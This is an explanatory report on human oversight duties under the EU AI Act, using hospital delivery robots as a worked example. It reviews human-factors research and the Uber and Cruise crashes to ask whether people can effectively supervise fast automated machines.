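Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025 to providers and deployers of all AI systems, high-risk or not. According to *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), by the European think tank Interface, Article 4 originally required them to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level" of literacy among their staff. Since 27 July 2026, they have only had to take measures to "support the development" of literacy, without guaranteeing a specific level for any individual. The recitals explain that the stricter duty burdened smaller companies in particular.

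The amendment did not relax the training requirement for overseers. Cabral (2025) distinguishes the general understanding of AI that Article 4 is meant to spread from the competence and training that Article 26(2) requires of people who oversee a high-risk system. Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025) also notes that deployers have to train overseers under Article 26 in any event. Both were published before the amendment, which has made the distinction more important. A hospital can now send its porters on a general AI course without guaranteeing what each of them learns, but the person who supervises its robot must have the necessary competence. If she fails an exercise in stopping the robot, the hospital has to train her further or assign someone else.

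In its 2025 answers on Article 4, the European Commission warned that simply asking staff to read a system's instructions might be "ineffective and insufficient". It was discussing the article's old wording, but reading the instructions is still unlikely to be enough for someone who may have to stop a machine. A course certificate doesn't prove much either, since Interface finds no published evidence that any AI literacy programme does what Article 4 requires. A hospital would learn more by staging a fault in an empty corridor and timing the supervisor's response.

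Until Article 26 applies, the AI Act imposes only the weaker duty on an organisation that already runs such a machine, though workplace safety law may require more.

### A hospital with twenty delivery robots

In this example, a hospital has twenty robots that carry meals, linen, medicines and blood samples, with one supervisor on duty at a time. The example assumes that the robots are high-risk and that the AI Act's duties apply to the hospital directly. Such robots are normally machinery, though, and Article 26 does not apply directly to machinery.

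A week has 168 hours, so keeping one supervisor on duty around the clock takes at least five people working 36 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. The hospital has to train all of them and decide who covers breaks. Logistics staff suit the role better than ward nurses, who have patients to look after. Nurses and cleaners should know how to stop the robot in front of them, but that doesn't make them the assigned overseers. The hospital could hire an outside control room, since Article 26(2) does not require the overseers to be employees, but it would still be responsible for the oversight.

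The supervisor watches a floor plan that shows each robot's position, speed and load, along with alerts and longer-term patterns, such as a corner where robots keep braking hard. Even if her attention never lapsed, she would have time for only so many robots. If each needs help once an hour for two minutes, twenty robots take up forty minutes of every hour. That is manageable on average, but if a lift fails and six robots need help at the same time, the last one waits ten minutes, so every robot has to be safe while it waits.

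The hospital also controls some of the input data. If it turns a storeroom into a dialysis ward and leaves the old map in the system, the resulting error is largely its own fault.

| Event | What the supervisor does | Whom the hospital informs | What the hospital keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parked bed blocks one robot | Sends it another way | Nobody outside | The automatic log |
| One robot's wheel jams and it scrapes a wall | Takes that robot out of service | The provider | The log and a fault report |
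| Two robots fail to notice patients on crutches | Stops all twenty, because they run the same software | The provider or distributor and the authority, without undue delay | The log, the time of the stop, who decided and why |
| A robot knocks a patient down and breaks her hip | Stops all twenty until the hospital knows that the others are safe | The provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities, immediately | The same records, plus the robot's stored data |
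| The supervisor's screen freezes | Stops all twenty, because nobody can oversee them | The provider | How long the failure lasted and where the robots stopped |

Article 26(5) requires the hospital to suspend use after patients were missed and to report the broken hip. The other responses are sensible practice, and the maker's instructions might require them.

Stopping the fleet can also harm patients. One robot may be carrying blood for an operation, and several may block a corridor when they stop. The supervisor can use her authority freely only if porters can take over urgent deliveries within minutes and the robots pull over before they stop. Paying for those porters is arguably part of the "necessary support".

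The Act does not specify who may end a suspension. If the fault is in the shared software, ten minutes without an incident do not show that it is gone. The provider should find the cause, and someone who is not responsible for delivery times should approve the restart. Keeping the robots running in basement corridors that patients never enter would be risky without good evidence that the danger does not exist there, because Article 26(5) requires the hospital to suspend "the use of that system".

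If the robots send their logs only to the maker's servers, the hospital may have no logs under its control, so its purchase contract should entitle it to a copy. Keeping logs for six months is often not enough, since a patient with a broken hip might sue two years later. The robots can't record the rota, the training results or the reason for each stop, so the hospital should keep these too. But data protection law limits how long the hospital may store camera images of patients, because they are personal data.

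The exemption for older systems also covers a fleet in service before 2 August 2028, but a public hospital would have to comply by August 2030 if the robots are intended for public authorities.

### Who oversees a high-risk device at home?

Because a private person at home is not a deployer, nobody in a house with a high-risk gas boiler has to monitor it, keep its logs, report an accident or turn it off when it looks dangerous. The maker must still collect and review information about how the boiler performs in use and report serious incidents, but it will often learn of a problem only if the boiler transmits data or the family calls. An authority can order a recall, but it also has to learn of the danger first.

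The exemption is reasonable, since few people would want the state to fine someone for deleting their home boiler's logs. But the family then has to rely on the safeguards the maker builds in, such as an automatic shut-off and an easy way to report faults.

Some households do have a deployer. A clinic that monitors a patient's pump is one example, and a landlord who lets flats as a business and controls their boilers may be another, even though the tenants set the thermostats. The position is less clear when use is both personal and professional. Article 2(10) exempts "purely personal" activity, but the definition of a deployer omits "purely", which could matter to a childminder who works in her own living room.

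### When the user becomes the provider

A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or otherwise becomes a provider under Article 25(1), takes on all the provider's duties, including the human oversight requirements of Article 14 and a new conformity assessment.

A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or changes its assessed purpose. The hospital can switch its delivery robots freely between two speeds if the maker assessed both. But if a technician unlocks a third, faster speed, the old tests no longer hold, because braking distance grows with the square of speed and more than doubles between 1 and 1.5 metres per second. The hospital would then probably become the provider. Retraining the robots to recognise patients in its own corridors could have the same effect even if detection improves, because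 the definition refers to compliance being "affected", not reduced.

A new use without a technical change is harder to classify. Suppose the hospital starts using the robots to lead confused patients back to bed. The rule on changed purposes covers only systems that were not already high-risk, and a substantial modification requires "a change to an AI system". The hospital could argue that it has not changed the system and is still a deployer. That argument would not help it much, because it would then be a deployer breaching the instructions.

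Once a deployer becomes the provider of a system, the original maker is no longer its provider but must still supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The Omnibus spelled out these duties and made breaches subject to fines. The duties do not apply if the maker clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. This exception is poorly suited to systems that were high-risk from the start.

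Article 25 also covers any "other third-party". Read literally, that could include a patient who rewrites the software of her own insulin pump, because the household exemption covers only deployers' obligations. A court would probably hesitate to treat her as a manufacturer.

### Fines and enforcement

A deployer that breaches Article 26 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a private hospital group with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum is €30 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two amounts applies, so a clinic with a turnover of €20 million faces at most €600,000. The Omnibus extended this relief to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown that category. The same limits apply to providers, including organisations that became providers under Article 25. An organisation that gives authorities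 misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

A public hospital may face no fine, because Article 99(8), as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, lets each member state decide how far authorities can fine public bodies. Two hospitals that make the same mistake with the same robots could therefore face very different penalties.

Article 99 sets no specific maximum penalty for breaches of Article 4, but member states must still provide penalties for any infringement. The recital that explains the softer duty calls AI literacy a priority "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions", which does not suggest strict enforcement.

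The size of a fine depends on factors such as negligence, the harm done, the precautions taken and whether the organisation reported the problem itself. A hospital that stopped its robots early and reported the problem to the authority would therefore have a good case for a lower fine.

National market surveillance authorities enforce these duties. For medical devices and other Section A products, the authority that already supervises the product normally does this. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council gave the Commission's AI Office exclusive power over some systems, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. This power excludes AI related to Annex I products and AI for critical infrastructure. For the remaining systems, the AI Office supervises deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the provider's group. A hospital or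 waterworks will therefore answer to a national authority, even if its machines run on a large AI company's model.

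## Can a person effectively supervise a machine that acts faster than they can?

A person usually cannot notice and stop a dangerous movement once a faster machine has begun it. People do better at slower forms of oversight, such as deciding where a machine may run or noticing over a morning that its performance is getting worse. The oversight rules in Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act are based on the assumption that a competent person with good controls will notice a problem and still have time to act. Psychologists have studied both parts of that assumption since the 1940s. Much of the best data comes from driving, so it applies only roughly to drug pumps and robot arms.

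### What automation leaves for people to do

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of the problem. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them whatever the designer cannot automate. In practice, the operators watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argues that people are poorly suited to both tasks, and that automation makes taking over harder.

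Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An operator who has only watched a chemical plant for a year may overcorrect when something goes wrong and she has to control it by hand. She also needs an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over within seconds does not have time to build that picture.

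A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than a person, then asks a person to monitor it. If the computer weighs more factors than she can, and faster, she can't verify its decisions as it makes them. She can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and they may look acceptable for too long because automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, a controller that keeps opening a valve to make up for a leak will hold the pressure steady until the valve is fully open.

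The argument in Bainbridge's paper rests on other people's studies of process plants and cockpits, not on an experiment. It applies mainly to reliable automation, because operators stay in practice when a system fails every day. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most operator training, which is a problem for a company that bought one to save on skilled staff.

### How long drivers take to resume control

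Some cars drive themselves but signal the driver to take over when they reach their limits. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on these handovers. It defines takeover time as the time between the car's signal and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. A 2019 meta-analysis it cites found an average of 2.72 seconds, with study means ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

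A car at 50 km/h travels 13.9 metres per second, so it covers about 38 metres in the 2.72 seconds before the driver does anything deliberate, and it needs further distance to brake. At the slowest mean response time, it would cover 275 metres before braking.

Designing for the average would leave many drivers with too little time, because a minority take far longer than the rest. Takeover time also varies with conditions. In one experiment in the review, heavy traffic increased it from about 2.6 to 3.5 seconds for young drivers, while a phone conversation in light traffic added only about 0.2 seconds. Results may also differ between real cars and simulators, perhaps because people stay readier in a real car. Across 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, the manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

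Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tested whether a seven-second warning is enough. They put 57 people in a simulator at 100 km/h, gave them a memory task, and asked each to take control nine times to avoid a collision scene ahead. Nobody crashed, but the drivers generally wanted more time, and in denser traffic they braked harder and came closer to a collision. They did best when five or six seconds remained after they had regained control.

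Those results are probably optimistic for a driver an hour into a trip. The participants had practised, and each request came within a minute of the automation starting, so they had little time to get bored. Much earlier warnings aren't a simple fix, because drivers may mistake them for false alarms.

Drivers can also still be in danger after they regain control. For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 real takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with driver assistance, which the driver has to supervise throughout. In 2,031 of the cases they analysed, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the time to collision stopped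 falling on average about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

This means that a designer has to allow for more than the moment when a hand reaches the wheel. It doesn't prove that the drivers made things worse, since many presumably took over because the gap was closing. The data are also somewhat encouraging for supervision, because in 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act while the assistance was still on.

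The hardest case is a failure without warning. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 45 people made five simulated city commutes with a system that steered and braked for them. Near the end of the last drive, the system did not respond to a 10 km/h sign or to a construction barrier 50 metres beyond it, while the display still showed the system as active. A driver travelling at 30 km/h had nearly six seconds from the sign to the barrier.

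Of the 22 people who had only ever seen the system work perfectly, 19 intervened after passing the sign or not at all. This is less alarming than it sounds, because nobody could see the failure before reaching the sign. It is more worrying that eight of the 19 came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and that two people in the group hit the barrier. The car had a camera that tracked drivers' eyes and warned them if they looked away for more than five seconds, but a driver can evidently avoid these warnings and still react late.

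The other 23 participants used a system that regularly announced its limits and handed back control. They trusted it less, and Nkusi and colleagues conclude that such experience keeps people watching and improves their interventions. This fits Bainbridge's point about practice, though both groups were small and mostly young men.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

In 1943, the British air force commissioned Norman Mackworth to find out why radar operators were missing German submarines. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps for two hours and report occasional double jumps. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) recount in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that detection fell steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that. Most later research has found a similar early drop.

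Bainbridge concluded from this work that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. If that is right, nobody can effectively monitor a valve controller that fails twice a year throughout an eight-hour shift. The controller needs an alarm instead, but it is then unclear who would notice if the alarm failed.

Researchers disagree about why detection falls. Hemmerich and colleagues cite evidence that people may still perceive the signal but become more reluctant to report it, partly because of motivation and effort. Shorter shifts are the remedy if overseers are tired, but if they have become reluctant to raise an alarm, a manager who complains about every needless stop will make the problem worse, however many breaks they get.

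Giving a bored overseer more to do does not ensure that they pay attention. Bainbridge points out that people can write down readings in a log without noticing what the numbers are. Failures sharpen attention, but perhaps only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer. The agents' work sometimes contained a defect that nothing flagged. Participants fixed 12 of 24 such defects straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

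The numbers are small and the agents didn't move anything physical, but the results suggest that the deliberate test errors recommended by Spain's AI agency would have to be frequent to keep people alert. Participants also often felt very confident after missing a defect. A hospital will therefore learn little about whether the person supervising its robot is in control by asking her.

### Too much trust, or too little

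Automation bias is the only psychological effect that Article 14 mentions by name. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that they believed an AI had suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Designers can't easily change a nurse's attitude to AI, but they can make rejecting a suggested dose as quick as accepting it.

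Trusting a machine too little is also common. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task with advice from an AI. Both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. If overseers of machines behave the same way, a warning about automation bias could encourage them to override a pump that is acting correctly.

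But the experiment could test only whether people followed bad advice, not whether they failed to act when the system gave no prompt. When a machine acts by itself, failing to act without a prompt is likely to be the more dangerous error, and it is how the two drivers in the Munich simulator hit the barrier.

### One person and several machines

Companies save little on labour if every driverless vehicle needs its own supervisor. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) tested what happens when one person helps several vehicles at once. Twenty-three young adults with no experience of remote control guided one to four simulated vehicles through road works. All the requests for help arrived together, and participants had two minutes to deal with them.

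Participants missed more requests, and waits were longer, when they supervised more vehicles. Their average workload rating, on a 20-point scale, rose from 5.5 with one vehicle to 9.5 with four. The method of control affected workload about as much. The average rating was 9.7 when participants drew each vehicle's path by hand and 6.1 when they chose among paths the vehicle proposed. Four simultaneous requests are a severe test for a novice, so the experiment doesn't show that one person can't supervise four vehicles. The experiment also had no video delay, which would have made the task harder.

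In every condition, the vehicle avoided collisions itself and the remote operators only decided where it should go, so their late answers caused traffic jams rather than injuries. A supervisor with the same workload who also had to prevent collisions would be in a much worse position.

Better interfaces can improve awareness. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) found that people monitoring autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft were more aware of the situation when they received touch signals, alone or with images, than when they received only images, and their workload did not rise. But the researchers measured awareness with a rating scale, and a person who feels better informed may still react too late.

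### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the automated driving system. The US agency that investigates transport accidents, the NTSB, reconstructed the last seconds:

- **About 6 seconds before impact:** the operator looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.
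- **5.6 seconds:** the system detected the pedestrian while the car was travelling at about 70 km/h. It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never predicted her path correctly.
- **1.2 seconds:** the system determined that a collision was imminent. Its design ruled out emergency braking merely to soften a crash, and relied on the operator instead.
- **About 1 second:** the operator looked up.
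- **0.02 seconds:** she began to steer. The car hit the pedestrian at about 63 km/h.

The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. A human therefore had enough time to respond at the start, but no longer did once the system had used up more than four seconds and the operator, who wasn't looking, had to handle the emergency. Even an attentive operator would have had to decide how long to wait for the car to brake by itself.

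According to the NTSB, the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road and the system, but it also blamed Uber. The company had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. It had also removed the second operator from its test cars, and it rarely checked whether operators were paying attention, though it had the means to. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, monitored attention in real time and made Volvo's braking system available again. The braking system would still help if both operators looked away.

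### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

A human had even less chance to intervene in the accident on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her at about 30 km/h and ran over her. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) uses reports that Cruise commissioned to reconstruct what happened next.

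The taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and set off again about a twentieth of a second later, with the woman still underneath. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and was designed to pull out of traffic. The taxi dragged her about six metres and stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact because it detected that its wheels were slipping. It had not detected that a person was trapped.

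Nobody was in the taxi or watching it continuously. Remote assistants in Arizona connected within five seconds, by which time the taxi was already pulling over. They saw a delayed video of the woman on the bonnet and heard the bumps. No human could have intervened in the twentieth of a second for which the taxi stood still. Koopman argues that it should not have moved again without at least an override from the remote team.

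Cruise says that its vehicle "unavoidably struck" the pedestrian. Koopman disputes this, because the technical report found that braking when she entered the vehicle's lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, would have prevented contact. Few people could have reacted that quickly without warning, although Koopman notes that some drivers would have slowed earlier on seeing a pedestrian stuck in the next lane. The remote assistants seem to have known almost at once that the vehicle had dragged her, yet Cruise's crisis team had to work this out for itself the next morning.

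Cruise, which has since stopped operating, recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to the *ODI Resume* (2025) that closed the investigation by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Cruise said an updated car would have stayed where it was. The recall changed the vehicle's behaviour, not its supervision, but it would also have made remote assistance more useful, because an assistant has time to look at the camera images while the car waits. Before the change, the assistant first saw the manoeuvre when it was already in progress. EU vehicle law similarly lets a remote operator confirm a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes.

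### The case against relying on oversight

Green goes further than Bainbridge, arguing in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that oversight rules can do harm. People can't reliably prevent the damage that a flawed algorithm causes, so the rules don't provide the intended protection, but they still make the algorithm look acceptable. Agencies gain "a false sense of security" and a way to avoid responsibility when something goes wrong.

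Green wrote about algorithms in government decisions, but the argument also fits the Tempe crash well. Because an operator was in the seat, Uber could treat emergency braking as her job and run a system that did not brake for a pedestrian. Uber would have complied with a law that required only that a person be present.

Green's argument is weaker for physical machines in two respects. A person can often see that a robot arm has left its usual path, whereas an unfair benefit decision looks much like a fair one, and a working stop button takes effect immediately. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) also gives examples of people who caught a system's errors, so the record of human oversight is not uniformly bad. Green's argument is strongest against a company that uses a supervisor to excuse a machine's weaknesses, and much weaker against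 one that adds a supervisor to a machine that is already safe.

Sterz and colleagues report that critics, especially Green, want evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone requires them to do so. Article 14 doesn't expressly require such evidence. A maker could gather it through a trial like the Munich study, by introducing a fault without warning after users have grown comfortable and recording how many stop the machine in time.

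### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and derive four conditions from it. The overseer needs causal power, meaning her actions can make a relevant difference. She needs "epistemic access", or enough knowledge of the situation to recognise the risk and choose a response. She needs self-control, which includes being able to stay attentive, and she must intend to do the job properly. All four are matters of degree, so an arrangement that is adequate for one machine could be inadequate for another.

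The table applies the conditions to two arrangements. In the first, a worker outside a fenced cell watches a robot arm and can press an emergency stop. In the second, a supervisor in a control room watches several driverless shuttles on video.

| Condition | Robot cell | Driverless shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Enough to stop the arm before its next cycle, but not to stop a fast swing | Enough to keep a waiting shuttle still or choose its route, but not to brake for a child |
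| Access to the facts | A direct view of the arm, but perhaps not of what its camera has missed | Only what the cameras, microphones and alerts deliver, after a delay |
| Self-control | Difficult over a long shift if the arm almost never fails | Difficult for the same reason, and several shuttles compete for attention |
| Fitting intentions | At risk if a stop costs the worker a bonus | At risk if the supervisor's targets reward punctuality |

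A supervisor's causal power depends mostly on the machine's speed and the delay before her response takes effect. If the arm moves at two metres per second and the worker needs one second to see the danger and hit the button, the arm travels two metres, probably its whole swing, before it begins to brake. A shuttle at 25 km/h covers about 22 metres if the supervisor's video is half a second late and she then takes the average 2.72 seconds to respond. Better training might shorten her response a little, but it would not remove the delay.

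Sterz and colleagues describe an overseer who slams the stop button when a factory robot is milliseconds from severely injuring a worker. They count this as a real decision, so she has self-control and could be effective. But a heavy robot arm needs longer than a few milliseconds to stop, so she would lack the causal power to prevent the injury, even with the right intention and reflex.

A maker can improve access to the facts more than any other condition. A screen in the cell could show which objects the robot has recognised, so that the worker would notice before the robot moved that it had missed a colleague. Sterz and colleagues observe that Article 14(4) mentions a system's output but not its input, even though understanding the input can be just as important. A dirty lens, for example, affects the input and may be visible well before it causes a bad movement.

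On their account, a person who meets all of the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk. The Cruise assistants could not be responsible for the taxi moving, since they had neither the knowledge nor the power to prevent it. The Uber operator had a brake pedal and a clear view of the road if she looked up, so she bears some responsibility. But Uber had made it harder for her to stay attentive and seldom checked whether she was.

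*Don't blame me* (2026) found a similar pattern in people's own judgments. Participants oversaw a drone that crashed, and those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. The study measured these feelings, not whether participants could have saved the drone. Still, it suggests that an overseer whose button never makes a difference may stop thinking of safety as her job, which is a risk for employers.

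### Oversight without a last-second rescue

A good reply to much of this evidence is that people can oversee a machine without having to take control at the last moment. They can set its limits, decide when to use it, and leave the fastest dangers to automatic protection. Bainbridge recommended much the same division in 1983. If a process can safely continue for several minutes, an operator has time to work out what is happening and shut it down. If it can fail dangerously within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response. Where no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge says nobody should build the process.

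In the robot cell, an engineer could cap the arm's speed and block off the part of the cell nearest the door. If anyone opened the door, a switch would stop the arm even if the worker hadn't noticed. The worker would then have tasks that people can do, such as spotting that the arm has been placing parts slightly further to the left all morning, or refusing to restart it until someone has found out why it stopped.

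A shuttle operator could keep the vehicles off a steep road in icy weather and limit them to 15 km/h outside a school. The shuttle would brake for a child by itself. If it hit something, it would stay still until a person had looked at the camera images. In most cases this would block traffic for a few minutes, which Cruise's design tried to avoid, but it would have kept the woman in San Francisco from being dragged.

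Automatic safety functions can also fail. The manoeuvre that dragged her was one, and it went wrong because it relied on the vehicle's mistaken assessment of the crash. As with the warehouse robot's laser scanner, the protection needs to be independent of the system it guards against. A door switch in a robot cell easily meets this requirement, but a shuttle's emergency braking may not, because it often has to recognise a pedestrian with the same cameras used to steer the vehicle.

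Limits set in advance also depend on someone imagining the danger. An operator who bans shuttles from icy roads may not think of wet leaves. A human who watches for gradual changes can catch some of what the designers missed, but can't be the only protection against an unexpected danger that lasts half a second.

### Does that satisfy Article 14?

Article 14 will bind the maker of a surgical robot with high-risk AI, but it won't directly bind the factory cell or an EU-approved shuttle, which fall under machinery and vehicle law instead. The robot's maker might limit the instrument's speed, program a forbidden zone around large arteries, and add a separate sensor that stops the instrument if it meets too much force. The surgeon would decide when to switch on the automatic mode.

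Most of the text is compatible with this design. Article 14(2) doesn't limit oversight to the last second, and Article 14(3) allows measures built into the product. The surgeon's decision to leave the automatic mode off fits Article 14(4)(d), which covers deciding "in any particular situation" not to use the system.

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system while it is in use, so choices made before the first cut are not enough. Article 14(4)(e) is about a person who intervenes or presses stop. The force sensor has the same physical effect, but it acts without a person. A strict reader would treat the sensor as risk management under Article 9, or as robustness under Article 15, and would still ask what the surgeon can do.

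The Act is probably best read as allowing automatic stops to support human oversight, but not to replace it where a person could still do something useful. The surgeon should have a stop control and a view of the planned movement, even though these will help only with errors that take a few seconds to develop. Since Article 14(4) requires only what is proportionate, the maker needn't promise that she can catch a slip lasting a tenth of a second, as long as the force sensor can.

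Under this reading, the maker must do more than provide a button and a warning in the manual. The experiments give little reason to think that awareness of automation bias is enough, and Article 14(1)'s general requirement of effective oversight is stricter than a requirement of awareness. If the maker's own trials showed that surgeons rarely noticed a frozen camera image, it would be hard to call the design effective just because the screen reminded them to stay alert.

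Sterz and colleagues expect the courts to decide case by case what "effectively" means, and criticise the list in Article 14(4) as too vague to settle it. A maker who relies on this division of work should therefore be able to show which dangers the surgeon handles, which the machine handles, and how much time each has to respond. If a danger develops too fast for the surgeon to react and the force sensor can't detect it, neither the stop button nor the instructions will protect against it, and the maker has to change the machine or restrict its use.
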